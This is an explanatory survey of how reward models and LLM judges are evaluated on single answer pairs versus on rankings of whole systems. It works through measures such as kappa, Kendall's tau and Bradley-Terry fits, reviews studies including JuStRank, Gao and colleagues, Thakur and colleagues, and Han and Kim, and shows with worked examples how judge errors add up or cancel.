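# Instance-level and system-level evaluation of reward models and LLM judges

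## Judging a pair of answers and ranking whole systems

A large language model (LLM) writes text in reply to a prompt. Many prompts, such as requests for advice, a summary or a story, have no answer key, and the only direct way to find out whether a reply is good is to have someone read it. Because human readers are slow and expensive, developers now use automatic judges for much of this work. These are models that score an answer or choose the better of two.

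Developers use judges to assess individual answers. They also add up thousands of verdicts to find out which of several systems (models or pipelines) is better overall. Researchers test a judge at the instance level when they check its verdicts on single answers or single pairs, whichever system wrote them. They test it at the system level when they check the ranking of systems that its verdicts produce. Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024) observed in *JuStRank* that earlier benchmarks tested judges only at the instance level, although people very commonly use judges to compare systems. Someone who needs a judge for ranking will therefore probably choose it by its score on single pairs.

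### What a judge takes in and gives out

A reward model takes in a prompt and one answer and gives out a single number, higher for better answers. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, describe how developers make one. Human labelers see a prompt with two answers and choose the one they prefer. The developers then copy a language model, typically replace its output layer with one that produces a number, and adjust the copy until the chosen answers tend to score higher than the rejected ones. If r₁ and r₂ are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, the training treats the chance that a person prefers answer 1 as

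P(answer 1 preferred) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of 1.1 means a chance of about 75%. The prediction depends only on the gap between the scores, so scores of 3 and 1 give the same prediction as scores of 103 and 101.

An LLM judge is an ordinary chat model prompted to assess answers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes three variants. The model can compare two answers and pick the better one or declare a tie, grade a single answer, or grade with a reference solution. On a small set of maths questions, providing a reference solution reduced how often GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer from 14 in 20 to 3 in 20.

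A chat model used as a judge replies in words, so its user has to choose what form the verdict takes and how to turn it into a score. Gera and colleagues tried four forms: a number from 0 to 100, a label from "Very Bad" to "Very Good", the probability that the model gives to "yes" when asked whether the response is good, and a comparison with the answer of one fixed system, the anchor. They call each set-up a realisation of the judge. In comparisons, the order of the two answers can sway the verdict. When Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 pairs of very similar answers in both orders, it reached the same verdict in only 65% of cases. To correct for this, they asked twice, once in each order, and counted a win only if both verdicts agreed.

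### One table of verdicts, scored twice

Suppose three systems, A, B and C, each answer four prompts, which gives three pairs of answers per prompt and twelve in all. A person and a judge each mark the better answer in every pair. In this invented example, their verdicts are as follows.

| Prompt | A against B | A against C | B against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | human A, judge B | human A, judge A | human B, judge B |
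| 2 | human A, judge B | human A, judge A | human B, judge B |
| 3 | human A, judge A | human A, judge A | human C, judge C |
| 4 | human B, judge B | human A, judge A | human B, judge B |

Instance-level evaluation measures how often the judge and the person prefer the same answer in a pair. They agree on ten of the twelve pairs, a pair accuracy of 83%. Computing this figure doesn't require knowing which system wrote each answer.

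System-level evaluation ranks systems by how many comparisons they win. Each system takes part in eight comparisons. By the human verdicts, A wins seven, B four and C one, so the order is A, B, C. By the judge's verdicts, B wins six, A five and C one, so the order is B, A, C. The judge ranks the wrong system first even though it was right about five pairs in six.

Gera and colleagues describe the general case, in which a judge's scores form a grid with one row for each prompt and one column for each system. An aggregation rule (such as a mean, a median or a win rate) turns each column into one number, and sorting those numbers ranks the systems. The judge is evaluated by how closely this ranking agrees with a reference ranking, which normally comes from human votes.

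### Measures for pairs

Pair accuracy is the share of answer pairs on which the judge picks the answer marked better by the reference label. Random guessing yields 50%. The highest achievable accuracy is often well below 100% because people disagree about which answer is better. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human voters on more than 80% of comparisons, about as often as the humans agreed among themselves. Lambert and colleagues put the ceiling on some older preference collections between 60 and 70%. A pair accuracy of 70% can therefore be close to the ceiling on one test set and mediocre on another.

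Cohen's kappa measures how far the agreement goes beyond chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the table, the person chose the first-named system in 10 of the 12 comparisons and the judge chose it in 8. Two raters who chose at random at those rates would agree on 61% of pairs (10/12 × 8/12, plus 2/12 × 4/12). Kappa is then (0.83 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61), or 0.57. This value depends on how the pairs are laid out. If the experimenter had shuffled the sides so that the better answer came first half the time, chance agreement would be 50% and the same ten matches would give a kappa of 0.67.

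### Measures for rankings

A win rate is the share of prompts on which one system's answer beats another's. In the human verdicts, A's win rate against B is 75%. A win rate can also pool all opponents, as in the count above, where A won seven of eight comparisons. Pooling works well if every system meets the same opponents equally often. Otherwise, a system that has mostly met weak opponents looks better than it is.

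The Bradley-Terry model deals with this problem. It gives each system a strength and makes the chance of a win depend on the difference between two strengths. With strengths a and b,

P(A beats B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

A computer then finds the strengths that make the observed verdicts most probable. For the human verdicts in the table, these are about 1.4 for A, 0 for B and −1.4 for C, and only the gaps between them have meaning. The fitted model predicts that A beats B on 81% of prompts and C on 94%. The raw counts are 75% and 100%, and the predictions differ from them because every comparison affects every strength. Developers use the same formula to train reward models, but they apply it to two answers to one prompt rather than to two systems across all prompts.

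To compare two rankings, researchers mostly use one of two correlations. Kendall's tau looks at every pair of systems and asks whether both rankings put the two in the same order. It is the share of system pairs ordered alike minus the share ordered differently. Take four systems that humans rank A, B, C, D and a judge ranks A, C, B, D. There are six pairs of systems. The rankings agree on five of them (A and B, A and C, A and D, B and D, C and D) and differ on one (B and C), so

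tau = (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67

Identical rankings give a tau of 1, opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give a value near 0. The share of system pairs in the right order is (tau + 1)/2, here 83%. For the three systems in the table, the judge orders two pairs correctly and one incorrectly, so tau is 0.33.

Spearman's rho works from the distance between a system's places in the two rankings. If d is that distance and n the number of systems, then without ties

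rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

In the four-system case, B and C are each one place off, so the squared distances sum to 2 and rho is 1 − 12/60 = 0.80. The same swap lowers tau by a third of a point and rho by a fifth, so a rho from one study is not directly comparable with a tau from another. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* that rho is the more common of the two.

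### Who needs which

Training and answer selection depend on judgments of individual answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model under training writes an answer, a reward model scores it, and an optimiser shifts the model towards answers that score higher. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes several answers to one prompt and the user keeps the one with the highest score. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models this way with 16 candidates per prompt. Developers also filter training data by score and discard the poor examples. The candidates in RLHF and best-of-N typically come from one model, so the choice on each prompt matters, not the ranking of systems. A bad answer that scores too high can reach the user or the training run, even if the reward model is accurate on other prompts.

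Other decisions need a ranking of whole systems. Examples include building a leaderboard and choosing between two models for a product. In an ablation study, a developer removes one part of a training recipe to see whether the result gets worse, which means ranking two systems that differ very little. Gao and colleagues point to a similar use, comparing several versions fine-tuned from the same base model. For all these uses, any single verdict can be wrong without harm, as long as the totals put the systems in the right order.

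### Two kinds of yardstick

Pairwise benchmarks test single judgments. Lambert and colleagues released the best known, RewardBench, in 2024. Its four core sections hold 2,985 pairs of answers on chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning, with one answer in each pair marked as better. The reward model scores the two answers separately and earns a point if the better one gets the higher score, so random guessing would score 50%. Lambert and colleagues tested more than 80 models, and the best open one scored 89.0. Malik and colleagues followed with a harder version with 1,865 prompts. In most of its sections the judge must find one correct answer among four, which lowers the chance level to 25%, and leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the original.

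Human-vote leaderboards supply the reference for rankings. The standard one began as Chatbot Arena, a research project at UC Berkeley, and later became a company, LMArena, which shortened its name to Arena in January 2026. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes how a visitor to the website types a question, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for one before learning which models they were. A Bradley-Terry fit turns the votes into scores. The site collected about 30,000 votes in its first month in 2023, and the text leaderboard dated 22 November 2026 lists 427 models and is based on 9,241,799 votes (Arena, 2026). Its scores run from roughly 1,000 upwards because Arena multiplies the fitted strengths by 400 and adds 1,000, a cosmetic step that makes them look like chess ratings. The human reference ranking is itself an estimate, so Arena shows beside each rank the best and worst rank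 that the margin of error allows.

Gao and colleagues say that the human labels in pairwise test sets are usually of higher quality than crowd votes but cover far fewer systems. Some of these test sets do not record which system wrote which answer, which makes it impossible to rank systems from them.

In practice, a single model already does both jobs. Arena trained a reward model on its voters' choices between pairs of answers and uses it to place new systems on the leaderboard before enough people have voted. The reward model scores the new system's answer and a rival's, the gap between the scores is converted into a fractional vote, and these votes go through the same ranking procedure as human votes. Arena reports a rank correlation above 0.98 with the scores that live voting later produced. The company was evaluating its own product, though it tested on systems released after the training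 data ended.

Success of this kind does not settle how to choose between judges, because a judge that is more accurate on pairs may not rank systems better. Suppose a second judge, given the twelve pairs in the table, prefers A to B and A to C on every prompt, and B to C on every prompt but the first. It matches the human verdict on nine pairs, a pair accuracy of 75% against the first judge's 83%. Yet its totals are eight wins for A, three for B and one for C, which is the human order. These verdicts are invented and show only that this can happen, but Gera and colleagues and Gao and colleagues both report mismatches between the instance and system levels in real judges.

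## Studies that score the same judges on both tasks

Testing whether judges that are better at comparing pairs of answers are also better at ranking systems requires scoring the same judges on both tasks. Four studies do this in some detail, but they differ in how much else changes between the tasks. If the prompts, answers and human labels all change too, a judge's position relative to the others can shift for reasons unrelated to its ability to rank systems.

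### Forty-eight judges and one human ranking

Gera and colleagues collected about 32,000 answers from 63 systems to the 500 difficult user requests in Arena Hard, a public dataset. Ten LLMs judged every answer in each of the four realisations (a number, a label, the probability of "yes", and a comparison with the anchor). Each combination of LLM and realisation counted as one judge, which gave 40 judges, and eight reward models brought the total to 48. They then ranked the systems by mean score, median score, win rate and a Bradley-Terry fit, and compared each ranking with a human one.

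The human ranking came from about 300,000 votes on the harder English prompts in Chatbot Arena and covered 59 of the 63 systems. The public vote data listed the systems compared and the winner but not the prompts or answers, so the voters and the judges assessed different texts. Gera and colleagues consider the two sets of prompts similar enough because Arena Hard was designed to match this part of the site's traffic. Any remaining difference can still lower a judge's agreement with the human ranking, even if the judge scores accurately.

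These are the ten best judge models, each in its best set-up:

| Judge | Form of the verdict | Aggregation | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | label | win rate | 0.83 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B (reward model) | score | mean | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o | comparison with anchor | mean | 0.82 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | number | mean | 0.81 |
| Mistral Large | label | Bradley-Terry | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o mini | number | win rate | 0.81 |
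| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B (reward model) | score | mean | 0.80 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | number | win rate | 0.80 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B (reward model) | score | mean | 0.79 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | probability of "yes" | mean | 0.78 |

A tau of 0.83 means that the judge orders between 91 and 92% of system pairs the same way humans do. The tenth judge does so for 89% of pairs, so the whole table spans less than three percentage points. Two judges with the same tau can also get different systems wrong, so their rankings can differ.

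The table slightly overstates the judges' performance because it keeps only the best of several set-ups for each model, and finding the best one required the human ranking. Someone who fixes the set-up in advance should expect lower scores. With Bradley-Terry aggregation throughout, the 48 judges' scores range from 0.37 to 0.82, and half are below about 0.73.

Three of the ten places went to reward models with 8 billion parameters, which performed about as well as LLMs many times their size. Gera and colleagues take this as a sign that a model trained only on pairwise choices can also excel at ranking. This is evidence of a link between the two tasks, although their paper is most often cited for the gap between them.

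### The plot against RewardBench

Gera and colleagues' evidence for a gap is a plot of RewardBench accuracy against tau for the judges that also appear on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs. For the LLM judges, they used the results from comparing answers with an anchor, because RewardBench also involves choosing between two answers. They conclude that "better instance-level judges are not always better system rankers", but do not report a number for how closely the two rankings of judges agree.

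The plot also makes it hard to see how large the disagreements are. Accuracy and tau have different scales, so Gera and colleagues stretched both to run from 0 to 1:

rescaled score = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

Rescaling gives the worst judge 0 and the best 1, however close their original scores were. With Bradley-Terry aggregation, the best reward model has a tau of 0.819, Skywork has 0.778 and the weakest, Eurus-RM-7b, has 0.628. If the best and the weakest mark the ends of the scale, Skywork gets 0.79, which puts it a fifth of the plot's full height below the best model. The raw difference is 0.04, which amounts to about 35 of the 1,711 possible pairs among 59 systems. Accuracy is rescaled in the same way, so a gap of one point and a gap of ten can look alike. Some of the judges whose ranks differ between the two measures may have had nearly equal scores on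 both.

Gera and colleagues note that their LLM judges worked with "a slightly different realization from the comparative prompts used for RewardBench", and that some newer reward models may be "slightly overfitted to this test distribution". Together, these caveats cover both kinds of judge in the plot. RewardBench also has its own prompts, answers and labels. The plot shows that the order of judges changes between benchmarks, but it does not show whether the change of task is the reason.

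### Changing only the aggregation

Gao and colleagues designed a comparison that can. They took 12 LLMs as judges, from GPT-4 Turbo down to the small Llama 2 7B, and scored each in three ways:

- **Leaderboard ranking.** The judge compares the answers of 18 systems to a set of prompts. A Bradley-Terry fit turns its choices into a ranking, and the judge's score is the correlation of this ranking with Chatbot Arena's.
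- **Pair accuracy.** The judge's score is its accuracy on pairs of answers that a person has already compared.
- **Ranking from labelled pairs.** The data again consist of pairs with a human choice, but now they record which system wrote each answer. One Bradley-Terry fit ranks the systems by the human choices and another by the judge's choices. The judge's score is the correlation between the two rankings.

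In all three cases the judge picks the better of two answers and cannot declare a tie. This removes the difference in format that complicates the comparison with RewardBench.

The quality of the judges' leaderboard rankings varied widely. On the Arena Hard prompts, GPT-4o reached a Spearman's rho of 0.94, Llama-3.1-70B 0.93, and Llama 2 7B 0.28. On Alpaca Eval, an older set of 805 prompts, Llama 2 7B scored −0.13, worse than a random order would score on average. Qwen2.5-72B, the top judge in Gera and colleagues' table, came fourth of the 12 on Arena Hard and eighth on Alpaca Eval.

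The decisive test uses AlpacaFarm, a collection of human choices between answers from 22 systems. It is large enough, and records enough about its sources, to give every judge both a pair accuracy and a ranking score. Both scores use the same prompts, answers, systems, human labels and question to the judge, and differ only in aggregation. Gao and colleagues report that the orders in which the two scores place the 12 judges "differ substantially", so the best judge of pairs is not always the best ranker.

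When judges were ordered by how well they ranked systems, the order on AlpacaFarm closely resembled the order on the leaderboard, even though the systems and prompts were different. Judges that ranked systems well on one dataset tended to do so on the other, and this predicted ranking performance better than pair accuracy on the same data did. This is the best evidence so far that the ability to rank systems is partly separate from the ability to judge pairs.

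Gao and colleagues argue that the orders vary considerably, on the grounds that none of the correlations between them equals 1. Any two imperfect measurements of the same ability would fall short of that very demanding standard, and judges with nearly equal scores can swap places by chance. A fairer standard is how well two ranking tests agree with each other. Gao and colleagues put the correlation between the Arena Hard and Alpaca Eval orders at 0.98, although the ranks in their table give 0.90 by the usual formula. A mismatch between pair accuracy and ranking matters to the extent that it exceeds the disagreement between two ranking tests, and by their description the AlpacaFarm mismatch does.

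The result also comes from only one data set and 12 judges, several of them small models that few people would now choose. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions depend on the data and models they selected.

Gao and colleagues tried three further sets of labelled pairs: MT-Bench and the two halves of LLMBar, which tests whether judges notice that an answer has failed to follow its instructions. One half of LLMBar contains answers from real systems, and the other contains answers produced with adversarial techniques. The order of judges on the half with real answers was closer to the ranking results. Gao and colleagues suggest that this is because adversarial answers do not come from the kind of system that a ranking covers. If they are right, part of the gap between pair benchmarks and rankings comes from the choice of pairs, and choosing different pairs could narrow it.

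### Frequent errors and a nearly correct order

People often disagree about which answer is better, so low pair accuracy doesn't necessarily mean a judge is poor. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Judging the Judges* by using trivia questions. Nine systems answered 400 TriviaQA questions, which come with reference answers, and each judge marked every reply as correct or incorrect. Individual human annotators matched the majority mark on 98.5% of replies, so a judge that disagreed with the human marks was nearly always wrong.

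The judges were 11 LLMs and two rules that use no model. One rule accepts a reply only if it exactly matches a reference answer. The other, called "contains", accepts any reply that includes a reference answer. Thakur and colleagues measured agreement with Scott's pi, which has the same formula as Cohen's kappa but calculates chance agreement from the two raters' pooled marks. The best LLM judge, Llama 3 70B, reached a pi of 0.88, compared with 0.96 among humans. Mistral 7B reached 0.66 and "contains" reached 0.64.

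The table gives the percentage of replies that each judge accepted.

| System | Human | Llama 3 70B | Mistral 7B | "Contains" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.5 | 92.8 | 96.3 | 70.0 |
| Llama 2 70B, base | 83.8 | 86.5 | 90.5 | 68.0 |
| Llama 2 13B, base | 72.8 | 75.5 | 80.8 | 60.0 |
| Llama 2 70B, chat | 72.3 | 75.8 | 82.5 | 59.5 |
| Mistral 7B, base | 71.8 | 73.5 | 80.3 | 57.3 |
| Llama 2 7B, base | 62.5 | 64.3 | 72.5 | 50.8 |
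| Mistral 7B, chat | 60.8 | 62.5 | 72.0 | 44.0 |
| Llama 2 13B, chat | 56.5 | 64.0 | 74.8 | 46.3 |
| Llama 2 7B, chat | 56.0 | 57.0 | 69.0 | 39.0 |

The "contains" rule rejects many correct replies and scores every system 10 to 22 points too low. Because it lowers all the scores, it puts only two adjacent systems in the wrong order. Thakur and colleagues report a rho of 0.99 with the human ranking for "contains" and 0.98 for Mistral 7B, which is too lenient. The percentages in the table yield slightly lower values, 0.98 and 0.93. By either set of figures, the two judges ranked the systems nearly correctly, though they were often wrong about single answers.

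This result does not show that "contains" ranks systems better than Llama 3 70B, for which the same calculation gives 0.97. Llama 3 70B misplaced two pairs of neighbours, and one of those pairs, the 13B base model and the 70B chat model, had human scores two questions apart out of 400. With only nine systems, one such swap can change the order of the judges. The study can show that a judge that is mediocre at marking individual answers may still rank systems well, but it includes too few systems to determine which of several good rankers is best.

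The tolerance for error has a limit. Gemma 2B, the smallest judge, had a pi of only 0.26. It placed GPT-4 Turbo fourth, and its scores give a rho of 0.78. The task also made ranking easy, since the human scores were spread from 56% to nearly 92%. Thakur and colleagues point out that people usually use judges on harder material, where there is no reference answer and humans disagree.

### The same votes at both levels

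Chatbot Arena's votes would have suited Gao and colleagues' comparison well, but at the time the public data lacked the prompts and answers. A later release includes them, and Han and Kim (2026) used it in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* to measure agreement and ranking on the same material. They preregistered the study, fixing the hypotheses, the prompt and the analysis code before collecting the main results.

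Their hypothesis was the common reading of the earlier work, that judges disagree with people about single items but still rank systems well. They would count it as confirmed only if the median kappa across judges was below 0.6 and the median tau was above 0.8.

Han and Kim took 4,000 battles between nine systems from conversations with a single question in which the voter had picked a winner. A battle is one prompt with two anonymous answers and one vote. Five judge models from three companies evaluated each battle with the answers in both orders, and conflicting verdicts counted as a tie. Han and Kim had planned to include a sixth judge but dropped it after seeing the results of three others. They disclose the change and attribute it to the lack of a hosting account.

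| Judge | Kappa | Tau | Rho | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 14.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 17.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 13.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 11.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 22.1% |

The hypothesis failed because the median tau was only 0.67 (95% interval 0.56 to 0.72), although the median kappa of 0.22 was well under the limit. Leaving out GPT-6 Luna, the weakest judge, raises the median tau to 0.78, which is still too low. Of the 36 system pairs, the two best judges each ordered 34 as the voters did, the two larger Claude models each ordered 30, and Luna ordered 21. Random guessing would match the voters on 18 pairs on average.

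The kappas understate how well the judges agree with the votes. The sample contains no tied votes, so every tie a judge declares counts as a disagreement. If the first and second answers win about equally often, Flash-Lite's kappa of 0.30 corresponds to matching the vote in about 70% of the battles where it named a winner, and Luna's 0.05 to about 54%. Each battle also has only one vote, which limits the agreement any judge can reach.

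The threshold for tau, 0.8, was also strict. With Bradley-Terry aggregation, only eight of the 48 judges in Gera and colleagues' study exceed it. The hypothesis's failure therefore contradicts those earlier results less than it seems to. It mainly counts against a generous summary of them, that nearly any judge is good enough for ranking.

The order of the judges is more informative for comparing the two tasks. Ranking them by kappa gives the same order as ranking them by tau, except that two pairs of judges tie on tau. Choosing the judge with the highest agreement on single battles would have given one of the two best rankers. This counts against the strong version of the divergence claim, that a judge's score on pairs is a poor predictor of how well it ranks.

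There are small exceptions. When Han and Kim took the majority vote of the five judges, it had the same kappa as Haiku to two decimals but a lower tau (0.78 against 0.89). On the battles in languages other than English, Haiku had a lower kappa than Flash-Lite (0.28 against 0.33) but a higher tau (0.89 against 0.83). With nine systems, a tau difference of 0.06 amounts to one more pair of systems ordered correctly.

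It is hard to say how far the result generalises. There were only five judges, and they ranged from near chance to 70%, so even a loose link between the tasks could have put them in the same order. Much of that range comes from Luna, which ran with its reasoning turned off, so Han and Kim cannot tell whether the model or the setting caused its weak performance. They also checked what tau each judge would get if it made errors at random at its measured rate, and every judge's actual tau fell within the resulting range. The rate of agreement alone could therefore explain the rankings, although a test with nine systems would probably detect only large departures from randomness.

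### Two separate claims

People often conflate two claims about judges. The first is that a judge can disagree with humans on many individual answers and still rank systems well. The second is that the order of judges from best to worst differs between the two tasks, so a judge that is better than another at comparing pairs of answers may be worse at ranking systems.

The first claim can be true while the second is false. Suppose aggregation raises every judge's accuracy, so that a judge with 60% accuracy on answer pairs reaches 80% on pairs of systems, and one with 70% reaches 95%. Modest judges would then rank systems well, but the judge with the highest accuracy on answer pairs would still always be the best choice. Han and Kim's results look much like this.

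The evidence for the first claim is good. "Contains" and Mistral 7B support it on trivia, where there is little doubt about the human labels, and Flash-Lite and Haiku support it on ordinary requests. Gemma 2B and Luna show that it stops holding when agreement gets low enough. The claim is useful because it means a cheap judge with an unimpressive score on single answers may be good enough for a leaderboard.

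Only the second claim implies that pair benchmarks mislead people who are choosing a judge for ranking. Its main support is the AlpacaFarm comparison by Gao and colleagues. Their 12 judges differed widely in ability, so a substantial change in their order between tasks is more surprising than it would be among similar judges. The RewardBench plot also supports the claim, but only weakly, because it has too many other possible explanations.

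Further support comes from *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026), which compared ranking accuracy with three common checks on judges: whether their verdicts match the labels, stay the same when the order of the answers is swapped, and are consistent with one another (a judge that prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C). In a simulation and on two collections of texts with human ratings, all three checks correlated only weakly with ranking accuracy. Brocai and Becker attribute this to pairs of nearly equal quality, which produce most of the errors but hardly affect the ranking. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) describes a mismatch in best-of-N sampling too, with judges that have strong overall agreement but order the candidates poorly.

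Han and Kim's five judges are evidence against the second claim, and so, to some extent, are the small reward models that do well at ranking after training only on pairs. The two studies that hold the data fixed, one with 12 judges and the other with five, therefore give conflicting evidence. Neither is large enough to establish how often the order of judges changes, or whether it changes much among the strong judges that a developer would consider.

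## How errors on single pairs add up in a ranking

A judge's errors affect a ranking only by changing each system's total, and errors in opposite directions cancel out in that total. How well a judge ranks systems therefore depends on how its errors are distributed among them.

### The sum and the difference

Let systems X and Y answer the same prompts, and let people prefer X's answer on a share w of them, with no ties. The judge can go wrong in two ways. On a share a of all prompts, X's answer is better but the judge picks Y's. On a share b, Y's answer is better but the judge picks X's. These cover all its errors, so

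pair accuracy = 1 − (a + b)

The judge's count of wins for X starts from the true share w, loses the wins it wrongly gives to Y, and gains those it wrongly takes from Y:

judge's win rate for X = w − a + b

Accuracy depends on the sum of the two error rates, a and b, while the ranking depends on their difference. If X is the better system (w > 0.5), the judge ranks it first as long as a − b is less than w − 0.5.

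In a fairly close contest, people prefer X to Y on 55% of prompts (w = 0.55). Judge A agrees with people on 90% of prompts, but all its errors go against X, so a = 0.10 and b = 0. Its win rate for X is therefore 0.45, and it ranks Y first. More prompts make this wrong ranking more likely, because they bring the measured win rate closer to 0.45. Judge A has a 95% chance of getting the order wrong with 270 prompts, and is practically certain to get it wrong with 3,000.

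Judge B errs at random on 35% of prompts, whichever answer is better. That gives a = 0.35 × 0.55 = 0.1925 and b = 0.35 × 0.45 = 0.1575. Its accuracy is only 65%, but its win rate for X is 0.515, which is on the right side of one half. Random errors pull a win rate towards 0.5 without carrying it across. For an error rate e that is the same whichever answer is better,

judge's win rate for X = 0.5 + (1 − 2e) × (w − 0.5)

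so X keeps its lead whenever e is below one half.

The cost of random errors is a smaller lead, which takes more prompts to detect. Over n prompts, Judge B's measured win rate varies around 0.515 with a standard deviation of √(0.515 × 0.485 / n). It stays above 0.5 with 95% probability once the lead of 0.015 equals 1.645 standard deviations, which takes about 3,000 prompts. The same calculation for other error rates, with w still at 0.55, gives these figures:

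| Accuracy, with random errors | Judge's win rate for X | Prompts for a 95% chance of the right order |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.550 | 270 |
| 90% | 0.540 | 420 |
| 80% | 0.530 | 750 |
| 70% | 0.520 | 1,700 |
| 65% | 0.515 | 3,000 |
| 60% | 0.510 | 6,800 |
| 55% | 0.505 | 27,000 |

On 500 prompts, the size of Arena Hard, Judge B would get the order right about three times in four, and Judge A about once in 100. Judge A is an extreme case, but a judge can reverse the order even if some of its errors favour X. At 90% accuracy and w = 0.55, this happens when the judge makes more than three errors against X for each error in X's favour.

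### What accuracy alone can guarantee

If we know only a judge's accuracy, we have to allow for the worst case, in which every error goes against the better system. The win rate is then w − (a + b), which stays above 0.5 only if the total error is below w − 0.5. The accuracy must therefore be above 1.5 − w, which is 95% when people prefer X on 55% of prompts, 90% when they prefer it on 60%, and 80% when they prefer it on 70%.

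Judges rarely match human votes that often. Flash-Lite, one of the two best judges in Han and Kim's study, matched about 70% of the votes where it named a winner. At that level, the guarantee covers only pairs in which people prefer one system on more than 80% of prompts. Flash-Lite still ordered nearly all the system pairs as the voters did, so most of its disagreements with them must have cancelled out. No one could have predicted this from its accuracy, and its accuracy doesn't show whether the same will happen with the next system.

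Han and Kim also measured how many verdicts each judge needed to reliably pick the system that voters preferred. They took 23 pairs of systems in which one had won at least 60% of the human votes, and drew repeated random samples of 25, 50 and 100 verdicts for each pair. A judge passed at a given sample size if at least 95% of the samples favored the voters' choice. Haiku and Flash-Lite passed with 25 verdicts on 22 of the 23 pairs, whereas human votes needed 50 or more on eight pairs. Sonnet failed at all three sizes on six pairs, Opus on eight and Luna on 16.

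Failing at 100 verdicts does not by itself show that a judge resembles Judge A. A judge with 35% random error would also fail, because it would need about 750 prompts for a pair with w = 0.60. Luna's errors look more systematic than random. On the 23 pairs where the human votes had a statistically clear winner, Luna produced a clear winner on 14, and it chose the wrong system on seven of those. Purely random errors at Luna's rate would have left nearly all its win rates too close to 0.5 to give a clear winner. Random error could explain the correlation between Luna's overall ranking and the human one, but it is much harder to explain the results on individual pairs that way.

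### What averaging removes and what it keeps

The same point holds for judges that give scores. A simple model of the score for one answer is

score = quality + offset for the system + noise

The noise in a judge's scores varies from answer to answer and averages zero. The offset is how much the judge tends to overrate or underrate a given system. Averaging over n prompts shrinks the noise by a factor of √n but does not change the offset.

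Suppose that, on a scale of 0 to 100, X's answers deserve an average of 72 and Y's an average of 70. The noise on each answer has a standard deviation of 20 points, and the judge also underrates X by 3 points. That bias is hard to detect on a single prompt because the noise is so much larger. Averaging reduces the noise to about 0.9 points over 500 prompts and 0.2 over 10,000, but it doesn't reduce the bias. The averages therefore settle at 69 for X and 70 for Y, and the judge ranks Y first even though X is better.

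Offsets affect a ranking only if they differ between systems. If a judge scores every system 10 points too low, the order stays the same. This is largely why the "contains" rule in Thakur and colleagues' trivia study scored every system far too low but still ranked them almost correctly.

An offset can arise even if the judge cannot tell which system wrote an answer. A preference for long answers produces an offset in favour of systems that write them. The size of this offset can depend on the prompts, since the same system may write long replies to requests for advice and short ones to factual questions. The averaging argument also assumes that errors on different prompts are independent. If a judge misreads every coding answer in the same way, adding a thousand more coding prompts will not average out the error.

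The main theoretical reason Gera and colleagues give for testing judges on rankings is that tests on single answers ignore how errors are distributed across systems.

A judge can misstate every system's score and still rank the systems correctly. Suppose it accepts 90% of good answers and rejects 80% of bad ones, whichever system wrote them. A system with 80% good answers then gets a score of 76% (0.9 × 80 + 0.2 × 20), and one with 50% good answers gets 55%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a formula for the point where this error changes sign, which is 67% good answers for this judge. The judge underrates systems above that point and overrates those below it. The scores move closer together but stay in the same order because the error rates are the same for every system. A judge with error rates this low could change the order only if those rates differed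 between systems.

### Accurate judges that reverse the order

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, work out the theory for any evaluation in which each answer is a success or a failure. Success can mean a correct answer, a safe one or a win over a rival. They define judge bias as the judge's average score for a system minus the system's true average score. In the notation above, bias is b − a and agreement is 1 − (a + b).

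Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge with agreement r can have a bias as large as 1 − r in either direction. It could overrate one system and underrate another by that much, so agreement alone guarantees the order only when the true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r). For two systems that play each other, the scores are w and 1 − w, and this condition becomes the guarantee derived earlier. Leading models often differ by only a few percentage points, so they conclude that, without further assumptions, a judge would need more than 99% agreement on every model to be sure of ranking them correctly.

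Worst cases may be rare, and this kind of bound doesn't show how often they occur. Dorner and colleagues also give a reason to expect problems when the systems are better than the judge. In their example, the judge's answers serve as the answer key for a test of yes-or-no questions. Every system is right wherever the judge is right, and also on some questions the judge gets wrong.

Suppose the judge answers 84% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, and three systems answer 90%, 95% and 100% correctly. Suppose also that all three systems are right whenever the judge is right, so they agree with it on that 84%. On the other 16%, a system agrees with the judge only when it is also wrong. This happens on 10% of all questions for the first system, 5% for the second and none for the third. The judge therefore scores the systems at 94%, 89% and 84%, the reverse of their true order, because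 it marks a system down for correctly answering a question the judge gets wrong.

The example depends on how the judge's errors overlap with the systems' errors. If the judge's 16% of wrong answers were unrelated to the systems' mistakes, the better system would still score higher, just as X did under Judge B. Dorner and colleagues defend their assumption by citing earlier research on image and text classifiers and similar models, which found that different models make similar mistakes and that a better model is mostly right wherever a worse one is.

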